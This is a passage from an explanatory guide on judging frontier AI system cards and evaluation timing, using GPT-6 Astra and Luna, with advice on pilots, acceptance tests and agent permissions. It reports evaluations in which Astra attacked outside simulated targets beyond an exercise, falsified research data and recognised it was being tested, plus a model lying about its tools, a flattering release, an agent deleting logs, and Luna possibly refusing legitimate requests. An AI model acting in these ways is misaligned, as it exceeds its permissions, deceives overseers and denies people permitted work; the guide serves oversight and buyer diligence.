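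Some of the reporting is imprecise. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of debugging OpenAI's own research, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for High. The text doesn't give that threshold, so a reader can't tell how close Astra came to it. In the appendix of 22 September, OpenAI instead describes the result as below the *Critical* threshold, which can also be true.

The card doesn't list test dates, but readers can work out some of them. OpenAI built one hacking test from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026, and it quoted Astra's results in a post on 1 September, so it must have finished that test in August or on the day of the post. It designed another test, with decoy targets, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and quoted those results in the same post. Both tests therefore ended less than eight weeks before release.

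#### What the outside testers add

SecureBio's results broadly agree with OpenAI's after accounting for refusals. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI reported a score of 55.78%, or 63.11% if it counted every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio excluded refused questions and reported 57.8%. Excluding them from OpenAI's results gives about 60%. The remaining two-point gap is small enough to be due to chance, or it may come from the different checkpoint.

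AISI put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, for example by inserting malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. Every target was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

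AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, but there is strong evidence that it ran those 999 simulations before customers had the model. The current Astra card contains the figures above, and OpenAI's change log doesn't list them as a later addition. Socket was also discussing AISI's evaluation by 8 September. AISI may have run some of the report's other tests later, since its follow-up experiments were still going when the card came out.

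The later report also includes AISI's finding that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than OpenAI's previous models did. The card's account of AISI's test includes no comparison with earlier models, and OpenAI's headline was that Astra was better aligned.

AISI may not have had the comparison ready by 3 September. The two organisations also tested different situations, so both findings can be right. Still, a buyer who read only the card wouldn't have known that an independent tester found the new model worse than earlier ones on a serious measure.

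Apollo finished testing Astra before release but could say little about the model from the results. Apollo had the model for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples mentioned that it was being tested. Because of that and the short testing window, Apollo didn't think the low rates were substantial evidence either way.

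Little is public about US testing of Astra. In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the model, which shows that they were in contact but not that anyone tested it. OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with CAISI, the US testing centre, and a US official later said it was American policy to review every new frontier model first. US officials therefore probably examined Astra before launch, but no result is public, and OpenAI attributes none of the findings in its card to a US agency. The sensible checklist entry is "unknown", which counts neither for nor against OpenAI.

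We can say with high confidence that Astra belongs in the first case, where testing was finished and published by release. The weakest point is whether the versions tested match the version sold, because readers still have to rely on OpenAI for that.

### GPT-6 Luna, with a thinner record

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, of which Luna is the faster and less expensive. OpenAI put Luna's test results in an appendix to the Astra card, so anyone looking for a card with Luna's name on it may miss them.

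| What to look for | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests for the High level | Reported | Reported |
| Biology tests for the Critical level | Reported | Absent; OpenAI says that they weren't required |
| Automated cyber tests | Reported | Partly reported: five of Astra's six |
| Expert-led cyber tests | Reported, with the targets' names withheld | Absent |
| Self-improvement tests | Reported | Partly reported: two of Astra's five |
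| Safeguards | Partly reported | Partly reported, mostly by reference to the GPT-5.6 card |
| Outside testers | Several | None named |

OpenAI explains the missing Critical biology tests for Luna by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that stayed below the Critical thresholds. Luna scored lower than Sol on all four High tests, so it should stay below the Critical thresholds too.

That reasoning is sound only if the lower scores mean that Luna knows less. Refusals can hide a model's ability, which is why OpenAI also counted Astra's refusals as correct answers on these tests. It gives a single score per test for Luna and doesn't say whether it made the same adjustment. It notes that Luna may tend to refuse requests more broadly, including legitimate ones. If so, Luna could have scored below GPT-5.6 Sol partly because it answered fewer questions.

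OpenAI's conclusion is still probably right. It did run the Critical tests on GPT-6 Sol, the more capable of the two new models, and Sol reached none of the four thresholds. The cyber results also support the conclusion. On the test built from recent browser flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and Luna never succeeded.

Luna also belongs in the first case. OpenAI published results on release day and stated that its leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient. Confidence is only moderate because readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of which tests it could skip, with no outside tester's account to compare it with. If OpenAI had left out the Critical tests without giving a reason, confidence should have been low. This assessment doesn't apply to the October update, which a buyer has to check separately, starting from the first step.

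### What outsiders can't find out

A developer may run 20 tests and publish the results of only 15. The rows missing for Luna could be tests that OpenAI never ran or tests that it ran and left out, and the appendix doesn't show which. Companies sometimes volunteer awkward results, as when OpenAI published Astra's scores on two biology tests that it was about to abandon and explained what was wrong with the tests. But readers learn about such tests only when the company chooses to mention them.

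Security is a good reason to withhold some results. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. It showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only to selected outside experts. But a company could also cite security to hide a badly run test, and the public couldn't tell from the missing results which had happened.

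Outsiders also struggle to learn how much a finding influenced the decision to release a model. Occasionally the effect is visible, as when Axios reported that Astra's early cyber results led OpenAI to slow the release and add safety testing. But no public document shows how much weight OpenAI's leaders gave to AISI's 60 simulated attacks, whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected to the launch, or what result would have stopped it. The company writes that its internal report "informed" the group's recommendation, but that doesn't show whether the report changed anyone's mind.

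### Disclosures that would settle the question

The most useful addition to a card would be a dated log of tests. Each entry would give the test's name, who ran it, the version and setting tested, the start and end dates, and the date someone judged the result. The log could leave out dangerous details and still let a reader sort most releases into the right case within minutes.

The log would have to identify each version by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. If the fingerprint listed for every test matched that of the released model, the developer would have tested the version it released. Anyone could calculate the fingerprint of an open-weight model, but an auditor would have to work inside the company to do so for a closed one. The fingerprint should also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, since changing either can alter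 what customers get.

Fingerprints could also help a company that has good reason to publish late. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, finishes its tests on 20 February and releases its model on 2 March, but needs until April to fix a weakness described in its report. On 2 March it could publish a fingerprint of the finished report. When it posts the report on 13 April, anyone can calculate the report's fingerprint and compare it with the one published on 2 March. A match would show that Harrow had written the report by release day and hasn't changed it since.

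The method wouldn't prove that the report was honest. It would also fail if Harrow blacked out even one line, because any change produces a different fingerprint. If Harrow published a separate fingerprint for each section, readers could still check the sections it released in full.

External evaluators should also be free to publish their testing dates immediately, even when they have to publish their findings later. On 3 September, AISI could have posted one line naming the version of Astra it had tested and the dates it had access. Buyers would then have had this information 25 days before AISI published its report.

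## What users and organisations should do in each case

GPT-6 Astra is in the best of the four cases, yet an insurer couldn't learn from its system card whether the model can sort claims letters correctly. OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Government testers look for similar dangers. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give American and British testers their models before release, and Microsoft described the aim as reducing risks to national security and large-scale public safety, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

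Some cards also include results for everyday uses, such as Astra's score on a health test, but none covers work like the insurer's letters. A buyer can use the four cases to judge how carefully the developer looked for severe harm before release, but has to find out separately whether the model suits the job.

### Risks to the user and risks to other people

Users can reduce some risks by checking the model's answers for mistakes and not giving it private data, which it may leak. If the model works as an agent (taking actions through other software), they can also restrict what it may do, to make it less likely to do something nobody wanted.

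Users can't stop strangers from misusing a model by avoiding it themselves. If an accountant refuses to use a model because its weapons tests are unfinished, an attacker can still use it through another account or, if the weights are open, run a private copy. The unfinished tests are therefore a poor reason for the accountant to avoid using the model for help with a spreadsheet. Officials and journalists do have good reason to press the developer about the tests, and a large customer can make its purchase depend on their completion.

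A company that builds a product on the model is in a different position, because it may itself give strangers access. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute tried 1.8 million times to break the safeguards of 22 models and succeeded with every model. The company should therefore assume that someone will get past the model's safeguards, however well the developer tested them, and limit what that person could reach through the product.

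### Use now, pilot or wait

| Case | Individual | Builder | Organisation with sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and published by release | Use now, and check anything important | Pilot, then launch when its own tests pass | Pilot without sensitive data, then widen |
| Finished but published later | Use now for everyday tasks | Pilot now, and launch after reading the report | Pilot without sensitive data until the report appears |
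| Unfinished at release | Use now, except for tasks the missing tests concern | Pilot with staff, and launch only if the missing tests don't affect the product | Wait if the missing tests concern the model's conduct or safeguards; otherwise pilot |
| No public evidence either way | Use for low-stakes tasks, with no private data or account access | Build a prototype, but don't launch | Wait, unless the supplier or an outside tester fills the gap |

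In the second case, until the report appears, customers have only the developer's claim that it tested the model. Once a dated report shows that the developer tested the released version before releasing it, customers can treat the model as they would in the first case.

When testing is unfinished, what to do depends on which test is missing. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, is still running its biology tests. A law firm gains little by waiting, because its staff won't ask the model about pathogens. A builder about to launch a public chemistry tutor should wait. If the missing test is of whether the model tries to get around a refused command, the law firm should wait before letting it edit client files. The tutor is less affected because it can't edit anything.

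If a developer won't say what it tested, customers can't tell which risks remain, so the restrictions have to be broader. Customers' own tests can't fully replace the missing information, because few customers could afford enough runs to find a fault as rare as Astra's falsifying of research data. A company that won't answer questions at launch may also be slow to warn customers when something goes wrong later.

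### When the case shouldn't change the decision

Anyone can use any of these models to reword a party invitation. A mistake costs nothing, and the user will read the result anyway.

Which case applies also matters little where the stakes are very high, because even finished testing doesn't justify leaving the model unsupervised. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell clinicians who use its healthcare product always to verify the product's information and not to rely mainly on it in decisions about a patient.

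Official advice on agents is stricter still. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, and it makes no exception for models that a developer has tested thoroughly. It also suggests that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

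The agencies have good reason for this advice, because the methods for testing agents are immature and a good result may not carry over to a company's own systems. Many businesses will still find the advice too cautious, since an agent that never touches sensitive material can't do much of the work they want done. A business that goes further than the agencies advise should at least be able to stop the agent and undo its work. Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats an agent as unready if its owner can't "understand, monitor or contain" what it does.

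Which case applies therefore matters most for work between these extremes, where a mistake would do harm that people could correct, and for builders about to give the public access.

### What a preview's terms leave to the customer

Developers' terms for previews mainly determine who bears the loss if something goes wrong. OpenAI offers alpha, preview, early-access and beta services "as-is". It doesn't promise that customers' content will be secure or safe from loss, and it won't cover their legal costs, although it does so for some copyright claims over its ordinary services. Anthropic likewise warns in its *Service specific terms* that its previews may not be suitable for production use, meaning real work that customers or staff rely on.

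Google's rules depend on where the customer gets the model. Google says on its page for software developers that preview models may be used in production. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which apply to its cloud business, allow only testing and evaluation unless Google agrees otherwise, and forbid customers to show the output to anyone else. But the terms exempt a long list of models on its main business platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company could therefore break its contract by using one preview model for work that is permitted with another.

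Neither OpenAI's terms nor Google's cover whether the developer has finished its safety tests. A customer who sees a model labelled "preview" should check the contract and the test results separately.

Users still bear some of the risk once a model is generally available. OpenAI makes users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences. An individual who gives an agent a bank card should set a low spending limit and approve each payment.

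### Setting the model up so that it can't surprise you

A test result is useful only while the model stays the same, so a business should first choose a fixed version. On Google's service, a name such as gemini-3.5-flash refers to one stable model that usually doesn't change. A name such as gemini-flash-latest refers to whichever model is newest, and Google can switch it after two weeks' notice by email, so a business using that name could test one model in March and be selling another in April. The business should also record the reasoning level, its own instructions to the model and any filters. People who use a chatbot through an ordinary app usually can't fix the version, so they should recheck its work on important tasks from time to time.

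The business then runs an acceptance test, which means testing the model on the business's own work. NHIMG's *How should organisations test frontier models before production use?*, a guide from a company that sells security training, recommends separate tests for invented facts, leaked data, harmful code, refusals and hidden instructions. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. The guide also recommends deciding beforehand which failures will block the launch.

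An insurer might have the model sort several hundred letters drawn at random from last year's post. It would also keep a smaller set designed to make the model fail, such as a letter containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim, a request for another customer's details, and a form with the key page missing. It should score the two sets separately, because only the random letters show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A company without the skill to attack its own system can hire testers. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for firms that test AI systems.

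#### Permissions, data and a way to stop

The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's computers. An employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who has been on the network. The agent had permission to delete the logs, although the employee did not. The company could have prevented this by giving the agent access only to the files it needed for updates, and not to the logs.

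The same principle applies to data. A scheduling assistant needs the calendar of the person asking, but not everyone's. If an agent must be able to do serious damage, such as deleting records, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve each action beforehand. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It wants companies to run every agent in a sandbox that controls what the agent can contact, and to be able to halt it immediately. Harshil Parikh, of the security company Checkmarx, compared an agent in Professional Security to a user "who works nights and weekends and never asks permission".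 Someone has to be able to stop the agent without consulting others first. A company can rehearse this by switching the agent off halfway through a task and checking the state in which it leaves the work and any systems it was using.

#### Keeping the old model and watching the new one

A business that keeps the previous model ready can switch back to it if the new one fails or becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for 18 days. But developers retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and tells customers who use a cloud platform to check that platform's retirement dates separately. According to Google's *Model versions*, Google blocks new access to a stable model on its cloud service a month before retiring it, so a company should set up its fallback well before then.

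Preview models can be withdrawn sooner. Google gives at least two weeks' notice, and it announced in its release notes that an agent preview with a May 2026 date in its name would shut down on 5 October. Companies that ignore such notices may find that their systems stop working. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using them would fail.

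Once the model is in use, the business should log its inputs, outputs and tool use, and have someone read a random sample. Reading only the outputs that customers complain about would miss the errors that nobody notices.

### What 600 clean tests allow

Suppose the insurer tests the model on 600 randomly chosen letters and it sorts every one correctly. The 3/n formula gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3/600, or 0.5%. The insurer handles 20,000 letters a month, so the model could still missort up to 100 in an average month.

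Whether a person must check every letter depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a check takes two minutes and staff time costs £30 an hour, each check costs £1. Checking all 20,000 letters would cost £20,000 and take about 667 hours, roughly a month's work for four full-time employees.

| Cost of one missed mistake | Loss from 100 mistakes a month | Is it worth checking every letter? |
|---|---|---|
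| £5 | £500 | No; a random sample is enough |
| £200 | £20,000 | Break-even, if there really are 100 |
| £5,000 | £500,000 | Yes, until more tests lower the bound |

600 clean tests justify dropping the checks only if the upper bound on the error rate (0.5%) multiplied by the cost of a mistake is less than the cost of a check. If a check costs £1, a mistake must cost less than £200. If a mistake costs £5,000, the bound has to fall below 0.02%, which would take 15,000 clean tests. The insurer would probably keep its human checkers.

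These calculations assume that the checkers catch everything. If they miss one mistake in ten, up to ten a month will get through even with full checking. People who rarely find an error also tend to stop looking closely. If a mistake could not be put right, the insurer should require approval before the model acts, whatever the average cost.

The error rate may also be higher for some kinds of letter than it is overall. If 5% of the letters are handwritten, the test included only about 30 of them. Thirty tests without a mistake give an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate, so all 100 mistakes could fall among the 1,000 handwritten letters that arrive each month. The insurer could test several hundred more handwritten letters, or have people check all 1,000, which would take about 33 hours a month.

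Random checks after launch add to the evidence. If staff check 1,000 letters in the first month and find no mistakes, the insurer has 1,600 clean results in total, and the bound falls to about 0.19%, or 38 mistakes a month. After three such months, the bound is 17 mistakes a month. The insurer can then reduce its checks for mistakes that cost little with more confidence. It has to start counting again when the model changes.

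One failure among the original 600 would have raised the bound to about 0.8%, or roughly 160 mistakes a month. If the insurer then rewrote its instructions to the model and ran the same 600 letters again, a perfect score would prove little, because the insurer would have adjusted the system to fit those letters. It needs fresh letters for the second test, so it should set some aside at the start.

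### When to test again

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version, including one that replaces a preview | Run the full test set before switching |
| New filters, settings, instructions or tools | Rerun the cases they affect, plus a fresh random sample |
| A late or revised system card | Reread the reasons for the original decision; retest if a finding concerns the same kind of work |
| A reported incident | Compare the version, settings and permissions; if they match, restrict the model first and test afterwards |
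| A new kind of failure in the logs | Check more outputs, and add the failure to the test set |

A change of filters is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. Fable 5 came back with a filter that passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a builder that had tested only Fable 5 could have been giving its customers answers from a model it had never tried. Builders should therefore log which model gave each answer.

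Reported incidents often involve a set-up that customers don't have. In the cyber test that went wrong in July, for example, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. A company whose agents can't reach the internet has little reason to stop work over such a report, but one that lets its agents browse freely shares one of the two conditions and should consider cutting that access. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, written for accountants, also recommends training staff on the situations involving agents that they are likely to meet in their jobs.

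Somebody has to be responsible for this list, because two weeks' notice of a new model may be too little if it goes to the inbox of an employee who has left. Otherwise, two weeks is enough if the test set is ready, since grading 600 letters at two minutes each takes about 20 hours.

### Questions for a supplier

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model and version will we get, and how will you tell us about changes? | An exact version name, the settings and filters, and a notice period |
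| When did the last test your safety framework requires end, and on which version? | A date before release, and the version sold or a list of the differences |
| Which required tests did you skip or borrow from another model? | Named tests, with a reason for each |
| Who outside the company tested it, for how long, and what could they not conclude? | Names, dates, any government testers, and links to their own reports |
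| What have you tested that resembles our use? | Results for similar work, or a plain admission that there are none |
| What happens to our data, including when a preview ends? | Who can see it, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether it trains on it |
| How will you tell us about incidents, and can we go back to the old version? | A deadline in hours or days, a named contact, and a retirement date |

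A supplier that replies "We take safety seriously" or "the model passed all our tests" has not answered any of these questions. A supplier that admits it tested nothing like the buyer's work has given a useful answer, because the buyer then knows which tests to run. Buyers can rely more on an answer written into the contract than on one given in a sales meeting.

Many buyers get a model inside another company's software. That company may not know the answers, but it should be able to name the model and pass the other questions on to the developer. Small customers may get no reply from a large developer and have to rely on its public documents.

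A business also needs to answer these questions when a supplier gives it access to a restricted model. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that being let in doesn't make a business ready to use a powerful cyber model. The supplier grants access because it trusts the business, which still has to decide whether to trust the model with its own systems.

### What waiting costs

Waiting a short time after a release often gives buyers useful evidence. A buyer who waited a month after each launch would have seen OpenAI withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and could have read the late cards for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and AISI's report on Astra before using the models. A longer wait would have helped with some releases, such as GPT-4o in 2024, but a buyer waiting for a separate card for GPT-5.4 Pro would never have got one.

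Waiting also has risks, because the buyer keeps using something else in the meantime. Suppose the insurer's present model wrongly sorts 1% of letters, or 200 a month. The new model's upper bound is 100 a month, so each month of delay probably leads to at least 100 avoidable mistakes. If the insurer is waiting only for the developer's biology results, it is accepting those mistakes to get information that is irrelevant to sorting its letters.

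A model that has been in use for longer isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing less often than GPT-5.2 did, but lied about its tools three times as often. A buyer mainly worried about violence would have chosen GPT-5.4, while one mainly worried about this kind of lying would have chosen GPT-5.2. Anthropic also warns that models it has marked for retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones, though it gives no safety figures to compare.

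Anyone who decides to wait should write down what they are waiting for and until when. A hospital might wait up to six weeks for the system card and an outside report on how well the model protects private data. Meanwhile, it can build its test set and try the model on invented patient records. If neither document has appeared by the deadline, the hospital can ask the supplier the questions above, and choose another model if the answers are poor.
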